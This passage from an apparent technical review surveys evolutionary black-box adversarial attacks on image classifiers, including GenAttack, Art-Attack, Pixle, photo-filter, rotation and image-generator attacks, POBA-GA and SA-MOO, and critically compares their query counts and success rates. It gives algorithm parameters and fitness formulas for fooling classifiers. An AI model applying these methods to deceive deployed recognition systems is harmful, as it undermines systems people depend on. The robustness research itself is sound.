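The bigger change to the basic algorithm is that the attack evolves the noise at a smaller size than the image. Each candidate is a grid of 96 by 96 points with three colour values per point, or 27,648 values in total, which is about a tenth as many as at full size. The attack enlarges this grid to 299 by 299 before adding it to the image. The enlargement is bilinear, meaning that each new pixel is a weighted average of the nearest grid points. An average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so noise within the L-infinity limit on the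 small grid is also within the limit on the large one.

Before GenAttack, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had reduced the number of values in *ZOO* (2017), an attack that estimates gradients from queries. Alzantot and colleagues took the idea from *AutoZOOM* (2018), a later attack that also estimates gradients.

A smaller grid probably also makes each random change more effective. When every pixel gets independent noise, brighter and darker changes lie side by side and partly cancel out when the classifier combines neighbouring pixels. On the enlarged grid, each point shifts a patch of pixels about three pixels wide in roughly the same direction. But the attack can no longer produce very fine patterns. This didn't reduce the success rate on Inception-v3, although Alzantot and colleagues attribute the attack's slightly larger L2 distance, compared with a rival attack, to the small grid.

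The other change is to reduce mutation when progress stalls. A high mutation rate is useful at the beginning, when most values are no better than random and the attack has little to lose by changing them. Later, when many values already help, changing half of them at random is likely to undo more than it gains. GenAttack therefore sets the mutation rate and the step size as follows, where k is the number of times the search has stalled:

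- ρ = 0.5 × 0.9^k, but never below 0.1
- α = 0.4 × 0.9^k, but never below 0.15

The paper counts a stall whenever the best fitness hasn't improved for 100 generations. After five stalls, ρ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.30 and α from 0.4 to about 0.24. Early in the search, the code instead waits 300 generations while the target class trails the leading class by more than 0.40. It also mutates every value in the first ten generations.

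The mutation rate ρ falls to its minimum of 0.1 only after 16 stalls, or at least 1,600 generations without improvement. The median ImageNet run lasted about 2,200 generations, so most runs probably ended with a rate well above the minimum. Alzantot's instructions fix the rate at 0.005 for the version without either change, so the adaptive version always mutates at least 20 times that share of its values. Some of the improvement may therefore come from mutating much more throughout the run rather than from reducing mutation at the right moment, although the adaptive rate did do better than the fixed rates that Alzantot and colleagues tried.

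The main experiment applied both changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Alzantot's instructions include one example, in which the attack gets a picture of a squirrel classified as a "parking meter". The attack took 74,171 queries without the changes and 11,696 with them.

### Queries and success rates

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet. They used only images that the model classified correctly and chose a random target class for each. They allowed up to 100,000 queries per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a million on ImageNet. The table covers models without defences. They also attacked models with defences, in separate experiments.

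| Images | L-infinity limit | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| ImageNet, without the two changes | 0.05 | 100% | 97,493 | – | – |

The medians cover only successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack failed on 35 of the 1,000 images even though it was allowed more than 100 times its median number of queries on each. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack fooled the same model every time with about the same distortion, so adversarial images probably existed near most of these 35 too, but GenAttack didn't find them.

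The MNIST result looks like the strongest, but the attack was allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.30, or about 77 of 255 levels. That is six times the limit on the colour images.

### The comparison with ZOO

The GenAttack paper's main claim is that its attack needed about 2,100 times fewer queries than ZOO on MNIST and about 2,600 times fewer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it needed about 240 times fewer, but without the two changes it would have needed only about 27 times fewer.

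ZOO needs many queries because it estimates the slope for each value separately, at two queries per value. Chen and colleagues calculate that one full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, that is about an hour and a half, and a targeted attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates a small batch of values at a time, starting with those that seem most important, but each pair of queries still gives the slope for only one value. GenAttack's median run on ImageNet used about 2% of the queries needed for one full gradient.

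Alzantot and colleagues set GenAttack's limits to match the average L-infinity distance of ZOO's successful images. This favours GenAttack, which may change every pixel by that much. ZOO builds on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries to keep the L2 distance small, so its largest change may affect only a few pixels. However, ZOO's median query count on ImageNet covers only the 18% of images on which it succeeded. Those were presumably the easier ones, so fooling the rest would have taken more queries than the table shows.

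ZOO's results also vary considerably between papers. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) reports a 78% success rate for ZOO on targeted ImageNet attacks, compared with 18% in the GenAttack paper, though with a similar number of queries (2.11 million). It also reports that ZOO's untargeted attacks had 90% success with 15,631 queries. The very large ratios therefore depend partly on the choice of a targeted attack, where ZOO did worst.

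### Closer competitors

ZOO was also easy to beat by 2018. Two other groups were working on attacks that needed fewer queries at the same time, and Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with both of these attacks on Inception-v3.

| Attack | Median queries | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.75 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | 14,737 | 0.05 |

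GenAttack's advantage shrinks from a factor of hundreds to 15% and 25% against these attacks. Both estimate gradients, as ZOO does, but more efficiently. The AutoZOOM figure is for its first successful image, before any further queries to reduce the distortion, so its L-infinity distance is large and the comparison with GenAttack is hard to interpret.

The comparison with natural evolution strategies is cleaner because the limit is the same, but the 25% gap in queries may not be real. Ilyas and colleagues report a median of 11,550 queries in their paper, not 14,737, with 99.2% success on 1,000 images. They used the same type of network, the same limit of 0.05 and random targets. GenAttack needed only 4% fewer queries than that. Its median comes from 100 images, so a 4% difference could easily be chance, and its 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of 97%. The 2019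 comparison that gave ZOO 78% lists 34,128 queries for the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, about three times the figure they report. Settings and implementation make more difference than the choice between breeding candidates and estimating gradients.

The 2019 paper's own attack, ZO-ADMM, used 16,058 queries and had a 97% success rate. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, warns against comparing ZO-ADMM directly with other methods, because that attack worked under much looser restrictions.

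GenAttack was one of several attacks around 2018 that reduced the number of queries needed for a targeted ImageNet attack from millions to roughly ten to twenty thousand. It did this without estimating a gradient. But improved gradient estimation achieved nearly the same reduction, so GenAttack's improvement over ZOO can't be credited to evolution in particular.

Later attacks needed fewer queries than any of these. *Back in Black* lists two untargeted attacks on ImageNet models that succeeded at least 99% of the time within a limit of 0.05, one with an average of 73 queries and the other with 27. Targeted attacks needed even fewer when attackers used their own models. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker computes gradients on up to 20 other image classifiers and queries the victim model only to decide how much weight to give each classifier. This produced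 the chosen wrong class on more than 90% of images with an average of three queries, within a limit of 16 levels out of 255. GenAttack needs no other models, so it remains an option for an attacker who has none similar to the victim model.

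## Evolving filters, shapes and generated images

In the one-pixel attack and GenAttack, each candidate is a list of changes to pixel values. A candidate can also be a set of instructions for making a picture, such as "apply this photo filter at half strength" or "draw a pale circle here". Changing one number in the instructions can alter hundreds of pixels together. But the result may be far from the original by any of the usual distance measures, so the attacker often needs another way to keep it recognisable.

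### Pictures evolved from scratch

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images without starting from a photograph. They looked for images that a network would assign to a class with high confidence, and mostly got static or abstract patterns that people couldn't recognise. Their main tests used AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes, and LeNet, which classifies MNIST digits.

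They tried two ways of encoding a picture. The direct encoding stores every pixel value, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The picture begins as random noise. Each number starts with a 10% chance of being mutated, which halves every 1,000 generations, and is changed independently of its neighbours.

The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that calculates a pixel's colour from its position. Running it at every position produces the whole picture. For example, if the network sets brightness to the sine of 10 times a pixel's height, the picture has horizontal stripes. A mutation that changes the 10 to 20 doubles the number of stripes. Other mutations add parts to the network or swap the sine for another function, such as a bell curve, which makes the picture symmetrical. Nguyen and colleagues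 describe no crossover for either encoding.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive of the best picture found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. In each step it copies a random picture from the archive, mutates the copy and gets the classifier's probabilities for it. The copy replaces the stored picture for any class in which it has a higher probability. For example, if the best starfish so far has a probability of 0.30 and a mutated copy of the best lizard gets 0.35 for starfish, the copy becomes the new best starfish. A pattern that has stopped improving as one object can therefore still improve as another. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving towards one class at a time gave similar results but was less efficient.

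| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (1,000 classes) | Pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The encoding made no difference on digits but a large difference on AlexNet, where the direct encoding reached 99% confidence for only 45 classes. This is likely because a pattern network, like GenAttack's coarse grid, changes whole regions together, so its changes don't cancel out.

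The pattern encoding can produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognise, as it has on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which pictures will breed. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures too, but their fitness function rewarded only the network's confidence. To score well, a picture needed only the features that distinguish a class from the others. The best baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the best starfish had orange on blue.

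These fooling images show a different kind of failure from altered photographs, which keep the true class of the original. A fooling image has no original and no true class. An ordinary classifier can't label it "none of these", because its probabilities for the known classes must add up to 1. It could still spread the probability over many classes, so the failure is that it assigns nearly all of it to one.

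Nguyen and colleagues retrained each network with an extra class for fooling images and then evolved new images against it. This didn't help LeNet, even after 15 rounds. On AlexNet, one round cut the median confidence in the new images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the drawing style. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the new class.

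Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without evolution, by following the network's gradient. These images reached 99.99% confidence, but the method requires full access to the network.

### Overlapping transparent shapes

*Art-Attack* (Williams and Li, 2022) attacks a photograph by drawing overlapping transparent shapes on it. Each candidate is a list of these shapes in the order the attack draws them. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight and a triangle ten.

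Once all the shapes are in place, the attack clips every pixel value to within 0.05 of the original, the same L-infinity limit that GenAttack uses on colour images. Clipping reduces bright shapes to faint tints, which keeps the picture recognisable.

Although Art-Attack is described as evolutionary art, it is a random search that mutates a single list of shapes, with no population or crossover. Each mutation picks one shape and changes some of its numbers, either shifting them or sampling new ones, and occasionally changes the drawing order. The longer the search goes without improvement, the more likely it is to sample new numbers, and after 14 failures in a row it always does. GenAttack instead mutates less when it stalls. Because Art-Attack has no other candidates to fall back on, larger jumps are its main way out of a dead end.

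Williams and Li ran targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks. They used 100 images, targeted all nine wrong classes for each image, and allowed up to 10,000 queries per attack. The ranges in the table cover the results for the three networks.

| Shapes | Numbers to choose | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |
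| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |

The largest encoding in the table did best, so having fewer numbers to choose isn't always an advantage. The attack limits circles to a radius of about five pixels, so five of them can cover less than 40% of a 32-by-32 picture, while a hundred can cover all of it in small patches. Williams and Li suggest that networks are especially sensitive to noise in small patches. But they didn't limit the size of the triangles and rectangles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shape from that of size.

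They also report that Art-Attack beat GenAttack on all three networks, even with its worst settings, and needed up to 50% fewer queries with its best. But they ran GenAttack on an 8 by 8 grid, enlarged to 32 by 32, so it had only 192 numbers to adjust and could not produce fine patterns. If the worst settings include five circles, GenAttack must have succeeded less than 60% of the time in this test. In Alzantot and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test, without the small grid, it succeeded on 96.5% of images. That is about as good as Art-Attack with 100 circles, though the models and query limits were different.

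### Rearranging existing pixels

*Pixle* (Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) uses only colours already in the picture. It picks a small patch, usually three by three pixels, and copies each pixel in it to a random position elsewhere, overwriting what was there. The picture stays recognisable as long as only a small share of its pixels change, although the method doesn't limit how much any one pixel changes.

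Pixle tries up to 50 random rearrangements of the current picture, keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability the most, and repeats the process from that picture for up to 100 rounds. The paper calls this random search, but it could also be described as evolution with a single parent, up to 50 mutated children per generation and no crossover.

On CIFAR-10, Pixle fooled two networks on every image tested, changing only 20 to 27 pixels and averaging 119 queries on one network and 80 on the other. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98% of images with 341 queries and VGG16 on 99% with 519. ScratchThat, which uses differential evolution to draw coloured lines across a picture, reached about 82% on both ImageNet networks. It needed more queries than Pixle and changed more pixels on average, so Pixle's advantage on ImageNet doesn't come from making larger changes.

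The comparison with the one-pixel attack is less fair. The Pixle paper allowed that attack five pixels, and it fooled ResNet-50 on 48% of the ImageNet pictures, while Pixle changed an average of 156 pixels on the same network. The paper also lists almost exactly 5,100 queries for the five-pixel attack on every network, which is its full allowance. Every attack was supposed to stop at the first success, so the code may have kept running after the attack had succeeded.

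Selection still helps without a population. Ponponi and colleagues moved one pixel at a time and compared keeping the best of each batch of about 50 tries with accepting every improvement immediately. Keeping the best succeeded on 98.2% of images with up to 100 batches and changed about ten pixels. Accepting every improvement succeeded on 94.3% and changed 22 pixels, although it was allowed up to 10,000 tries.

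### Sequences of photo filters

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, evolved combinations of five filters modelled on Instagram's. Clarendon raises the contrast, for example, and Reyes gives photos a faded, old look. A candidate lists the filters in order, with two numbers for each. The intensity controls the filter's own effect, such as how much yellow and red it adds. The strength, s, blends the result with the picture before filtering:

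output = (1 − s) × unfiltered value + s × filtered value

If a filter raises a value from 0.50 to 0.70 and s is 0.25, the output is 0.55.

An outer search uses a genetic algorithm to choose the sequence of filters. Crossover joins the beginning of one parent's list to the end of another's, and the filters keep their settings. Mutation replaces a filter with a different one and gives it random settings. An inner search then tunes the settings of each new sequence.

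The best results came from using all five filters, and no filter can be repeated. That leaves only 120 possible orders, so the outer search is small enough that an attacker could try every one. Most of the difficulty must lie in tuning the ten settings. Crossover and mutation as the paper describes them would create repeats, and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm removes them.

The attack is universal, meaning one sequence has to work on all images. Baia and colleagues optimised the sequence on 200 CIFAR-10 images, then applied it to 9,800 others without further search.

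| Inner search | Success on the 200 pictures | Success on the 9,800 others |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5% | 63.8% |
| Contest with a random alternative | 61.0% | 56.3% |

The evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm did equally well. The contest, which changes the settings at random and keeps the better version, was only about seven points behind on new pictures. The paper counts any change of label as a success, even from a wrong label to the right one, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower. The search also favoured sequences that a detector would miss, and the detector caught only 3.4 to 4.5% of the successful pictures.

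Baia and colleagues looked at filtered pictures and restricted the filters' intensity and strength to ranges that seemed natural to them, rather than limiting the pixel distance from the original. That is a sensible way to choose the ranges, but they don't describe asking other people whether the pictures still looked natural, or were even recognisable, after five filters in a row.

Tuning the filters for each picture raises the success rate. Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Lie to Me* to stop software from reading emotions in photographs of faces, and fooled the classifiers more than 90% of the time in every test.

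An attacker who can compute gradients may not need evolution to design a filter. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that slides a small grid of weights across the picture and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The attack finds the weights by gradient descent. Evolution is more useful for ready-made filters, where the attacker has to choose the order in which to apply them as well as their settings.

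### Rotation, shift and the wrong distance

A rotation combined with a shift can be described by three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's size, or three pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gave 775 versions of each picture. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

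Evolution seems to add little here. A genetic algorithm with 50 candidates would use 775 queries in about 16 generations and could still miss a combination that the grid includes. The grid also works with label-only access, because the attacker only has to check whether the label is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues found that even a few random rotations and shifts usually fool a network.

Following the gradient did much worse than searching the grid, although it requires full access to the network. The network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so an attack that only moves toward higher error can get stuck at a local maximum. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms the grid's advantage, also with 775 points. A genetic algorithm might get stuck less often than a gradient attack,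 but testing every grid point takes so little computation that there is little reason to use one.

Searching a full grid of combinations becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With five values for each, three settings give 125 combinations, but the ten settings of five photo filters give almost 10 million for each order of the filters. A hundred circles have 700 numbers, which is too many for a grid search. Evolution is then worth trying, provided that good candidates tend to be near other good ones. Independent random guesses are still a useful check, because if many combinations fool the network, guessing will soon find one however large the grid is.

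Rotations and shifts also show why a small L-infinity distance is the wrong test for this kind of change. If the three-pixel image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) moves one place to the right and black fills the gap, it becomes (0, 0.20, 0.50). The largest change is 0.40, eight times the 0.05 limit. In a black-and-white picture of a digit, a small shift can turn a black pixel completely white, which is a distance of 1. Any L-infinity limit that allows this shift also allows every possible picture, including one of a different digit.

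Filters have a milder version of the same problem. Lightening every pixel of a photograph by 0.10 breaks the 0.05 limit but hardly affects what a person sees in it. Raising the limit to 0.10 would allow the lighter photograph, but it would also let an ordinary noise attack change each pixel by a different amount, up to twice the old limit.

Clipping works for Art-Attack's shapes but doesn't solve this problem. Clipping a rotated photograph to within 0.05 of the original leaves the original with a faint trace of the rotated version on top. The limits have to apply to the instructions instead, as with Engstrom and colleagues' 30-degree limit on rotation or the permitted range of a filter's strength. These limits are also only a substitute for human judgement, but they at least restrict something people can judge. The two kinds of limit also test different weaknesses, since Engstrom and colleagues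 found that training a network to withstand small L-infinity changes doesn't make it robust to rotations and shifts.

### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture resembling its training data. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a type that also takes the name of a class. An attacker can request an airplane and, without starting from an original photograph, search for a list of numbers that produces one the classifier gets wrong.

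Each candidate is an input to the generator, made up of 100 numbers for MNIST digits or 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. Crossover copies a stretch of numbers from one parent into the other. Each number can affect the whole image, so the child doesn't look like a collage of its parents' pictures. Mutation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, matching the spread of the starting values, so a single mutation can change a number substantially. The generator is supposed to keep the picture recognisable, since it learned to generate images of the requested class.

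Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared two fitness functions, f1 and f2:

f1 = 1 − highest probability

f2 = (1 − gap between the two highest probabilities) + (1 − probability of the requested class)

These invented results for a requested airplane show how they differ.

| Classifier's output | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane 0.98, bird 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bird 0.48, airplane 0.42 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Bird 0.98, airplane 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

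f1 gives a confident mistake the same score as a confident correct answer. f2 separates them, but both functions prefer a picture that leaves the classifier unsure. The results reflect this. Among the misclassified airplanes, the wrong class had a probability above 0.5 in 27% of cases with f1 and 74% with f2.

With f2, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the digits and 75% of the objects, compared with 24% and 58% with f1. These percentages count every image the searches generated, whereas a success rate usually counts each attacked image once. A search that finds one misclassified picture early can produce thousands of similar ones, each of which raises the percentage. The results also varied widely between classes. With f2, the search found 108,399 misclassified pictures of the digit 3 but only 1,698 of the digit 9.

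The same problem affects the comparison with a simpler search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also ran a local search that mutates one candidate and restarts from a new point after 1,000 evaluations without progress. With the same number of evaluations, the genetic algorithm found 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified objects. The paper gives 22% and 27% because it divides the difference by the larger number. A population that stays in a productive region will collect more misclassified images than a search that keeps restarting, but the local search may have found more varied ones. The totals also don't measure how soon each method would find its first misclassified image.

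A larger uncertainty is whether the classifier was wrong, because nobody labelled these pictures. The paper treats the requested class as the true one, but the generator can also make mistakes. If it is asked for a 3 but produces something that looks like a 9, a classifier that outputs "9" is right, yet the attack still counts as a success. In more than 70% of the cases where the classifier identified a requested 3 as another digit with over 90% confidence, that digit was 9.

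The search makes such cases more likely, because the fitness functions can't distinguish a classifier's mistake from a generator's. Nesmachnow and Toutouh picked generators whose pictures classifiers usually labelled as requested, which is some reassurance about ordinary inputs. But the algorithm selects for unusual results, and repeated mutations can push the input numbers outside the range the generator was trained on.

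Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people would classify all the generated images correctly, but they describe no test with people, and nobody could have checked millions of images by eye. A random sample of the misclassified images would be enough. People who don't know the requested class could label the sample, and only the images they assign to that class would count as attacks.

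## Fitness measures for success and visibility

The attacks described so far rank candidates by different measures. The one-pixel attack uses the probability of a single class, GenAttack uses the log odds on a target class, and the five-pixel attack adds a penalty for colour changes. The choice of measure can change which images the search breeds from, because two measures can rank the same pair of images differently.

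### How close the model is to an error

An attacker with score-based access usually picks one of these measures:

- The true-class probability, which an untargeted attack tries to lower.
- The target-class probability, p, which a targeted attack tries to raise.
- The margin, which is the true class's probability minus that of its strongest rival. An untargeted attack tries to push it below zero, where the model makes an error.
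- The log odds on the target class, ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which a targeted attack tries to raise.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the original picture shows a cat. The classifier returns cat 0.50, dog 0.45 and ship 0.05 for candidate A, and cat 0.40, dog 0.30 and ship 0.30 for candidate B.

| Measure | A | B | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | B |
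| Margin | 0.05 | 0.10 | A |
| Target-class probability, ship | 0.05 | 0.30 | B |
| Log odds, ship | −2.94 | −0.85 | B |
| Target-class probability, dog | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |

For an untargeted attack, A is closer to success. The model will classify it as a dog once slightly more than 0.025 of probability moves from cat to dog, while B needs twice as much. But B has two wrong classes close to the true class in probability, so a search guided by the margin could get stuck raising one that never quite overtakes the true class.

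The true-class probability doesn't always show whether an attack has succeeded. If it is above one half, the model must be right, and if it is below 1/K in a model with K classes, the model must be wrong. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. In a 1,000-class model, the true class can rank first with a probability of 0.01 if the rest is spread evenly. A one-pixel attack that stops when the true-class probability drops below 5% could therefore end with the image still classified correctly. With only two classes, the true-class probability is enough to determine success, because whatever one class loses the other gains.

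Converting probabilities to log odds keeps the candidates in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores, which Alzantot and colleagues use to pick parents. If the model's output varies randomly for the same input, the attacker may need to average several queries per candidate before any of these rankings is reliable.

### Fixed limits and weighted penalties

The simplest way to control visibility is to leave it out of the fitness function and set a distance limit, as *Sparse-RS* (2020) does. Every perturbation within the limit counts as equally acceptable, so making a small change smaller does not improve its fitness.

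EUPA is a genetic algorithm from 2024 that searches for one perturbation to use on many images. Its developers tried both a fixed limit on the perturbation and a search that treats visibility as a second objective. According to *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), they preferred the fixed limit because they saw little need to reduce visibility further. That makes sense if people stop noticing the change at around that limit.

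The five-pixel attack instead uses a weighted penalty, which applies throughout the search. Chen, Su and colleagues (2019), in *POBA-GA*, a genetic algorithm unrelated to the ZOO attack by another Chen, apply a penalty only after a candidate fools the model:

- Before success: fitness = p(strongest rival) − p(true class)
- After success: fitness = p(predicted class) − p(true class) − α × Z ÷ Zmax

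Z measures how visible the candidate's perturbation is, and Zmax is the largest Z in the population when the attack first succeeds. Chen and colleagues set the weight α to 3 because larger values hardly reduced visibility further, while the wrong class still led the true one by about 0.9.

Taken literally, the formula can rank a success below a failure. Suppose the model classifies one candidate correctly by a margin of 0.05, so the candidate's fitness is −0.05. The model misclassifies another by a margin of 0.10, but that candidate has half the maximum visibility, so its fitness is 0.10 − 3 × 0.5, or −1.40. The successful candidate would rank higher only if its Z were below 5% of the maximum. POBA-GA succeeded on at least 95% of images in its main tests, so the program presumably favors successful candidates in a way that the formula omits.

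### How POBA-GA breeds its candidates

POBA-GA's first population is random noise that varies in strength and number of noisy points. It then chooses parents by roulette, where each candidate's probability of being drawn is its fitness divided by the population's total. This works for the positive numbers in the paper's illustration, but every fitness is negative before the first success. If two candidates have fitness −0.05 and −0.45, the worse one gets 90% of the draws. GenAttack's printed crossover formula has the same problem.

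Every pair of parents goes through crossover, which uses an image-sized random pattern of zeros and ones. One child takes the first parent's noise wherever the pattern has a one and the second parent's elsewhere, and the other child gets the opposite.

Mutation in POBA-GA multiplies a few noise values by random numbers between 0 and 2. It can strengthen, weaken or remove existing noise, but it can't reverse the noise's direction or add noise to an untouched value. Under the printed formula, only one child in 1,000 mutates on ImageNet, or about four in an average run. If the program follows the formula, POBA-GA mostly recombines the noise it started with, whereas GenAttack relies mainly on mutation.

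Parents and children then compete in one pool, and the fittest survive. This step probably keeps roulette selection from harming the search, because a bad parent's children still have to outscore the best existing candidates to survive.

### The visibility score

Chen and colleagues argue that the eye barely registers very faint changes and can't easily tell a strong change from a slightly stronger one. Their score therefore follows an S-shaped curve. For a pixel changed by d on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds:

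1 ÷ (1 + e^(5.8 − 10d)) − 1 ÷ (1 + e^5.8)

Raising d from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.005 to the score, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.240, and raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.024.

The evidence for this curve is a set of nine versions of a small picture that differ in how strongly 30 pixels were altered. Chen and colleagues found the first two versions hard to tell apart, and also the last three, but they don't describe asking anyone else. For the attack, they changed the curve's constants from 10 to 15 and from 5.8 to 3, to exaggerate the differences between small changes. A change of 0.1 then adds 0.135, about 26 times as much as before, so the attack used a different curve from the one they had matched to what they could see.

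The attack fooled VGG19 on 96% of images with 5,000 queries whether it used Z or L2 distance, but Z produced an average L2 distance about a quarter smaller. The new score may make the search faster, but this test did not measure whether people find the changes less visible.

### POBA-GA's results

The table gives the untargeted results on VGG19, from 250 ImageNet pictures. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, sees only labels.

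| Attack | Success rate | Queries to first success | Total queries | L2 distance per pixel, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POBA-GA | 96% | 536 | 3,786 | 15 |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 1,686 | 4,647 | 62 |
| ZOO | 90% | – | 235,272 | 39 |
| Boundary Attack | 72% | – | 125,000 | 0.35 |

POBA-GA needed the fewest queries to reach its first success among attacks with a reported count, and used most of its total queries to shrink the perturbation. The paper overstates how small the perturbations were, describing them as at most one-fifth the size of ZOO's and AutoZOOM's. Across its three ImageNet networks, they were 38 to 61% of the size of ZOO's and 24 to 32% of AutoZOOM's. Raising α to 10 and using 54,000 queries reduced the distance to 0.81 millionths, which was still more than the Boundary Attack's.

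On MNIST and CIFAR-10, POBA-GA fooled the models on every image, with the first success after an average of 94 and 78 queries, respectively. Targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet pictures succeeded 80 to 84% of the time. The fitness measure for these targeted attacks compares the target class only with the true class, so it can reward a candidate that the model assigns to a third class.

Chen and colleagues also tested POBA-GA using only the model's predicted labels, estimating each candidate's scores from the labels of 100 noisy copies. Success on VGG19 fell from 98% to 73%, and the queries needed for the first success rose from 536 to 6,276. This is a 12-fold increase, although the paper reports it as "about 100 times". At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries can score only about 63 candidates, barely more than one population of 50, so many of these successes may have come from the starting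 noise.

Retraining the models on POBA-GA's images cut the attack's success rate to between 26 and 34%. Retraining helped much less against ZOO and AutoZOOM, which still fooled the retrained ImageNet networks 72 to 76% of the time.

### Ranking trade-offs

Multi-objective search compares candidates on each objective separately. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate dominates form the first front. Removing them and repeating the test gives the second front, and so on.

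In this invented example, lower is better for both objectives, and a negative margin means the candidate fools the model.

| Candidate | Margin | L2 distance | Front | Order if success comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.20 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | −0.05 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 0.10 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Q dominates S because it has both a lower margin and a smaller distance. P, Q and R don't dominate one another, so they share the first front. A weighted sum would rank one of them first, depending on the weight. If the attacker adds 0.02 to the margin for each unit of distance, P comes first. Adding 0.1 puts Q first, and adding 0.3 puts R first, even though R doesn't fool the model.

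The last column uses a rule from *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023). Any candidate that fools the model beats any that doesn't. Between two successes, the one with the smaller L2 distance wins, and between two failures, the one closer to success wins. Williams and Li call this a dominance relation, but it puts nearly all candidates in a single order, so it doesn't preserve candidates with different trade-offs.

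The SA-MOO attack starts with 24 altered pixels on CIFAR-10 or 150 on ImageNet. It adds −1, 0 or 1 to each colour value of those pixels. Because these steps are so coarse, the L2 distance can shrink only if fewer colour values change, so minimising it also tends to reduce the number of altered pixels. Untargeted attacks use the margin to measure progress. Targeted attacks use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which ranks candidates in the same order as the probability itself.

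The priority rule made a large difference to targeted attacks. With 1,000 queries per attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, SA-MOO succeeded 44.2% of the time with this rule and 8.6% with conventional fronts. Untargeted success was similar, at 84.4% and 82.5%. (The caption of the paper's table swaps the targeted and untargeted halves.)

The tiny population probably explains much of this. SA-MOO keeps two candidates and makes two children, so four compete for two places, as in the table above. With conventional fronts, P, Q and R tie, and a faint but useless candidate like R can take one of the places. Multi-objective search normally uses a larger population, which would have room for all three, but Williams and Li used a population of two in every experiment.

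A modified version of Sparse-RS, a random search with a single candidate, used SA-MOO's ranking rule. It matched SA-MOO's 44.2% success rate in targeted attacks on the same network, but changed an average of 21 pixels instead of 18. The ranking rule therefore seems to matter more for success than having a second candidate. Removing crossover didn't affect SA-MOO's performance.

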